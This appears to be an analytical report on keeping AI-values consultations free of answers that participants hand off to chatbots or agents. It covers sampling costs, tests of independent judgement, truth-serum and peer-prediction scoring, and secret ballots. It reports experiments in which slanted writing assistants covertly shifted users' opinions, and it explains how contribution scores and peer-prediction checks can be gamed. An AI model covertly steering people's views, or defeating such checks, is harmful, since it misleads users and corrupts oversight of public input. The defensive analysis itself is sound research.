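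Inviting people at random from an address register makes a consultation far more expensive to attack than one open to anyone with a credential. Suppose an organiser invites 20,000 of the 10 million addresses on the register, and 5% of the invitations lead to a participant, for a total of 1,000. Each address has a 1 in 500 chance of an invitation, so an attacker who wants six seats needs to control about 3,000 addresses, even if every invitation leads to a seat. At $50 per address, this would cost $150,000, compared with $300 for six credentials in an open consultation.

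An attacker could instead wait for the draw and bribe the people selected. The organiser can make this harder by keeping the list secret, but secrecy does not stop participants from letting software answer for them. Meeting in person helps with both problems, because any substitute has to be another human, and the organiser can check that person's identity against the invitation. Participants also hear the questions and one another's reasons, which no credential can ensure.

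Random selection prevents people from joining a consultation simply because they want to, but it cannot make up for the missing views of those who don't take part. A register of addresses leaves out people who have none, and attending is hard for carers and people who can't take time off work. With a 5% response rate, those who accept may also be more interested in AI or more trusting of the organiser than those who don't.

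## Testing whether an answer is the participant's own judgement

A participant who attends in person with a valid invitation may still repeat what a chatbot told them the evening before. To decide whether such an answer is the participant's own, an organiser could check where the view came from (*origin*), whether the participant stands by it after considering it (*endorsement*), or whether they can explain it and what follows from it (*understanding*).

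An answer should count as the participant's own judgement if they endorse it and understand it well enough to know what they are endorsing, even if the idea came from elsewhere. People get many of their opinions from relatives, friends and newspapers, and nobody discounts their votes for that reason. The source still matters when judging whether participants' answers are independent of each other, because answers from one source can share its mistakes.

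A test for AI use cannot show whether an answer is the participant's own judgement. Suppose an agent recommends voting for a rule that chatbots should refuse to write school essays, and gives its reasons. Marta votes yes without reading them. Tom opposed the rule at first, but he finds the reasons convincing and votes yes. Ruth finds them weak and votes no. The test would flag all three because they all used the agent. Yet Ruth's answer is the most clearly her own, and Tom endorses his even though it came from the agent, while nothing shows that Marta endorses hers.

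### When an assistant changes the writer's mind

People like Tom may not notice that an AI system has influenced them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested text whenever they paused. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side.

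People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the position it favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Convenience does not fully explain the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. Among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

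The researchers deliberately used a strong slant and a subject on which few people have firm views. A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, used more contested questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

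Tom would therefore pass a test of endorsement that day, and if the organiser asked whether AI had influenced him, he might honestly answer no. The assistant's influence doesn't disqualify his vote, since a friend could have persuaded him too, but one assistant can move thousands of people in the same direction, far more than a friend could. The organiser could tell Tom about the slant and ask him again. If he kept his new view, he might have good reasons for it, but the failed warnings suggest a real possibility that he would still be under the assistant's influence.

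Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help. An organiser could build this into a consultation by recording each participant's answer before and after they consult an agent. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with this sequence, in which people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their judgement in 32.7% of cases where an AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of cases where it agreed. The two answers would show that Tom changed his mind and Ruth did not, but they would show little about Marta, who could have her agent supply both.

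### Asking people about their answers

An organiser can also question participants or control the setting in which they answer.

| Test | Marta, who repeats | Tom, who was persuaded | Ruth, who rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question later, without help | May answer differently | Same answer if the persuasion lasts | Probably the same answer |
| Live follow-up questions | Struggles, unless an agent helps | Can probably explain | Can probably explain |
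| Supervised session without devices | Has to decide for herself | Brings his new view with him | Gives her own view |

Asking the same question again measures how stable an answer is. But the digital twin studies found that people often fail to match their own earlier answers, and an agent with a record of its previous answers could match them every time. If the organiser can't supervise the second round, perfect consistency is not evidence that a person made the judgement.

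An interviewer could test Marta's understanding with live questions, such as whether the rule should cover a pupil who wants help with one paragraph, or what would change her mind. But on a video call she could read out an agent's reply. Such interviews also favour articulate people, so someone with a firm view but little practice in defending it could do worse than someone who bluffs fluently.

A supervised session gives the best evidence that the answer came from the person at that moment, but it can't show how they formed the view beforehand. People may also answer sensitive questions differently with a supervisor nearby.

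Researchers can also rate the quality of a discussion, as Westwood did by having coders record how well speakers justified their statements. Such ratings can show whether a group exchanged reasons, but in a written discussion they would tend to favour agents. Wang and colleagues found that agents imitating real respondents kept slightly closer to the question than people did. In a survey on mental health at work, the agents answered about 10 open questions, compared with 2 for people.

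### Measuring a person's share of a text

Written reasons don't settle the matter, because Xu and Malkin point out that researchers cannot tell whether a respondent used AI to tidy up an answer or to generate all of it. A record of what the person typed into the assistant might help. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes this score:

human contribution = I(x, y) / I(y)

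Here I(y) measures how hard the final text y is for a language model to predict, and I(x, y) measures how much that difficulty falls when the model is given the person's input x. If the input lowers the difficulty from 100 units to 40, the person's contribution is 60%.

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, show that anyone can inflate this score by having the model copy a few random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, from the prompt. A model can hardly guess such a code without the prompt but can easily predict it with the prompt, so the code earns almost full credit while adding nothing to the argument. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the scorer had the full prompt and 15% when the codes were removed from the prompt.

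A second problem is that the record doesn't show who wrote the prompt, and a better formula would not solve it. Marta could ask one chatbot for opinions and paste them into another as her own notes. Suppose someone who wrote those notes herself would deserve a score of 80%, and Marta deserves zero. The two records are identical, so any method that relies only on the records must give both people the same score, which will be wrong by at least 40 points for one of them.

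### The Bayesian truth serum

Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes honesty the best policy, even when nobody can check their answers. Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed one such method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. Participants answer a question and predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer k receives:

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ × ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

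Here x̄ₖ is the share of participants who chose answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j. The first term, the *information score*, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, the *prediction score*, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The weight of the prediction score is α.

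The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing that either 60% or 20% of the public support the essay rule, with equal probability. A supporter then considers the higher figure 75% likely and predicts 50% support. An opponent considers it 33% likely and predicts 33% support. If support is in fact 60%, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 42.5%, so a yes receives an information score of ln(0.60 / 0.425) = +0.34.

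| Answer | Score if 60% support the rule | Score if 20% do | What a supporter expects | What an opponent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Supporters and opponents both expect to earn the most by answering honestly if everyone else does too, as Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019) explain in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that participants can earn at least as much under some dishonest patterns. For example, nobody would earn less if all participants swapped yes and no, although a crowd of strangers could hardly arrange this.

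The incentive to answer honestly can also be weak. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec found that honest and deceptive answers score almost the same if people already know how opinion divides, or if they give the same answer for different reasons. Both are likely in consultations on AI values, because developers publish earlier results, and a process that looks for agreement between opposing groups will often find people who support a rule for different reasons.

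Even when the truth serum works, it rewards only sincerity. Tom believes what he says, so his answer counts as honest no matter where the belief came from.

A shared chatbot undermines the method more seriously. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists conditional independence among its assumptions, meaning that once the true state of public opinion is fixed, one person's answer gives no further information about another's. Suppose 60% of the public support the rule, but 400 of 1,000 participants copy a chatbot that answers no and predicts 33% support. The other 600 answer honestly and don't expect any copying. Only 36% of all answers are then yes. The information score for yes falls from +0.34 to −0.07, and the score for no rises from −0.34 to +0.06. The copied answers also bring the result close to the chatbot's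 prediction. The copiers therefore earn a higher score than honest supporters without having thought about the question.

### Peer prediction and agreement without effort

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. In the original version, from 2005, the organiser had to know in advance how people's answers were related. In a later version, *correlated agreement*, the organiser can estimate this from the answers if people respond to many questions. In its simplest form, a participant gains a point for agreeing with another person on the same statement and loses one if their answer to one statement matches the other person's answer to a different statement. Someone who always answers yes gains nothing on average, because both kinds of match are equally likely for them.

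Participants who all copy the same chatbot do very well under this rule. In the next table, people and the chatbot each answer yes to half of the statements, two honest people agree on 70% of them, and the chatbot agrees with a typical person on 60%.

| Pair | Match on the same statement | Match on different statements | Score | Match on different statements with the same chatbot answer | Adjusted score |
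|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest people | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 52% | 0.18 |
| An honest person and a copier | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 60% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns show a remedy from Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The organiser asks a chatbot the same questions and compares different statements only if it gave them the same answer. Copiers then match just as often on different statements as on the same one, so their advantage disappears. Honest people keep most of their score because they agree about things that the chatbot's answers don't predict. With more than two possible answers, h and l count as a match if pairs of people give them more often than chance would produce when the chatbot's answer is k:

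P(h, l | k) > P(h | k) × P(l | k)

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on ratings of chatbot responses and of offensive comments. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters, who copied a language model, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, the method separated them from the original raters with an average AUROC of 0.85 on the chatbot responses, compared with 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement. On toxicity ratings, the gain was only from 0.89 to 0.91.

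The method is most reliable when the organiser uses the same model as the cheaters. Even then, two sets of answers from one model remained somewhat correlated, so real copiers' scores would not fall exactly to zero. The method also has no guarantee against people who mix their own view with the model's, for example by answering yes whenever either would. The raters answered 73 or about 180 questions each on average, while participants in Anthropic's 2023 consultation cast about 38 votes each, so their scores would be noisier.

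The score also depends on agreement with other people, which is a more basic problem for a consultation. Someone with sincere but unusual opinions could score no higher than a copier, and someone who usually opposes the majority could score below zero. Tom would lose credit wherever the chatbot had persuaded him, while a delegated agent that knew its person well would score as high as the person. Because the score measures what an answer adds to the model's default, it is useful for judging independence but does not show whether the participant endorses the answer.

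*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extends peer prediction to written answers. A language model estimates how well one person's text predicts another's, and one version accounts for a synopsis that everybody knows. A consultation could use a chatbot's standard answer as the synopsis, but the method relies on accurate estimates from the model.

These scores are safer for checking a whole consultation than for excluding people from it. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest using convergence in the same way. Answers become more alike as agents replace people, which can be a warning even when each response looks normal.

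### Proof and the secret ballot

Evidence that a choice was a person's own can also help someone who wants to buy or force that choice. A phone's signature on a completed ballot could stop an agent from changing the vote, but it would also let the participant show an employer or a vote buyer how they voted. A bonus from a truth serum may also reveal how they voted, because its size depends on their answer.

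In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005), the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a way to make such pressure useless. Each voter has a secret credential and can invent fake ones that look just like it. Someone under pressure votes with a fake while the coercer watches, or gives the coercer the fake, and later votes in private with the real one. The system discards the votes cast with fake credentials without revealing which they were, so the coercer never learns whether the vote counted. Voters still need to register unobserved and have one private moment to vote.

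This would also damage a market in lent credentials, because buyers could not tell whether they had paid for a fake. It would not stop Marta from willingly giving her agent her real credential. The organiser also could not ask her to defend her vote, because nobody could tell which vote was hers.

Organisers can reduce the conflict by checking the voting process while keeping each person's vote secret. Participants could vote in a booth without a phone, as in an election. An interviewer could test their understanding of a randomly chosen statement without asking how they voted on it. To measure how much remote voting changes the result, organisers could randomly assign some participants to booths and compare their totals with those of remote voters. People who refuse to travel would weaken this comparison.

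### Whether a remote test could ever be enough

The argument for remote tests is that deceiving the interviewer takes effort. A live interviewer can choose new questions in response to each reply, and Marta would have to relay an agent's answers convincingly. By the end, she might understand the arguments well enough to decide for herself. If the interviewer then let her confirm or change her vote, the test could lead her to a vote that reflects her own judgement, even if her original vote did not.

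The case against such tests is that a generated answer and an endorsed one can be identical. Marta and Tom cast the same vote after receiving the same recommendation, and an agent could give Marta any explanation that Tom might offer. Amin and colleagues' argument about written records applies here too, because no analysis can distinguish two histories that leave the same evidence. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest video monitoring and eye-tracking, which would make it harder to fake a person's presence, but Marta is present and can read an agent's words from the screen.

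The case against remote tests is stronger for any one participant, and it will grow stronger if devices that whisper or display an agent's replies become harder to notice. Remote tests can still be useful for a consultation as a whole, because making copying harder may reduce how many people do it. An organiser could then use the booths to estimate how far the remaining remote answers are from unaided ones, without having to certify that any particular remote answer is the participant's own.
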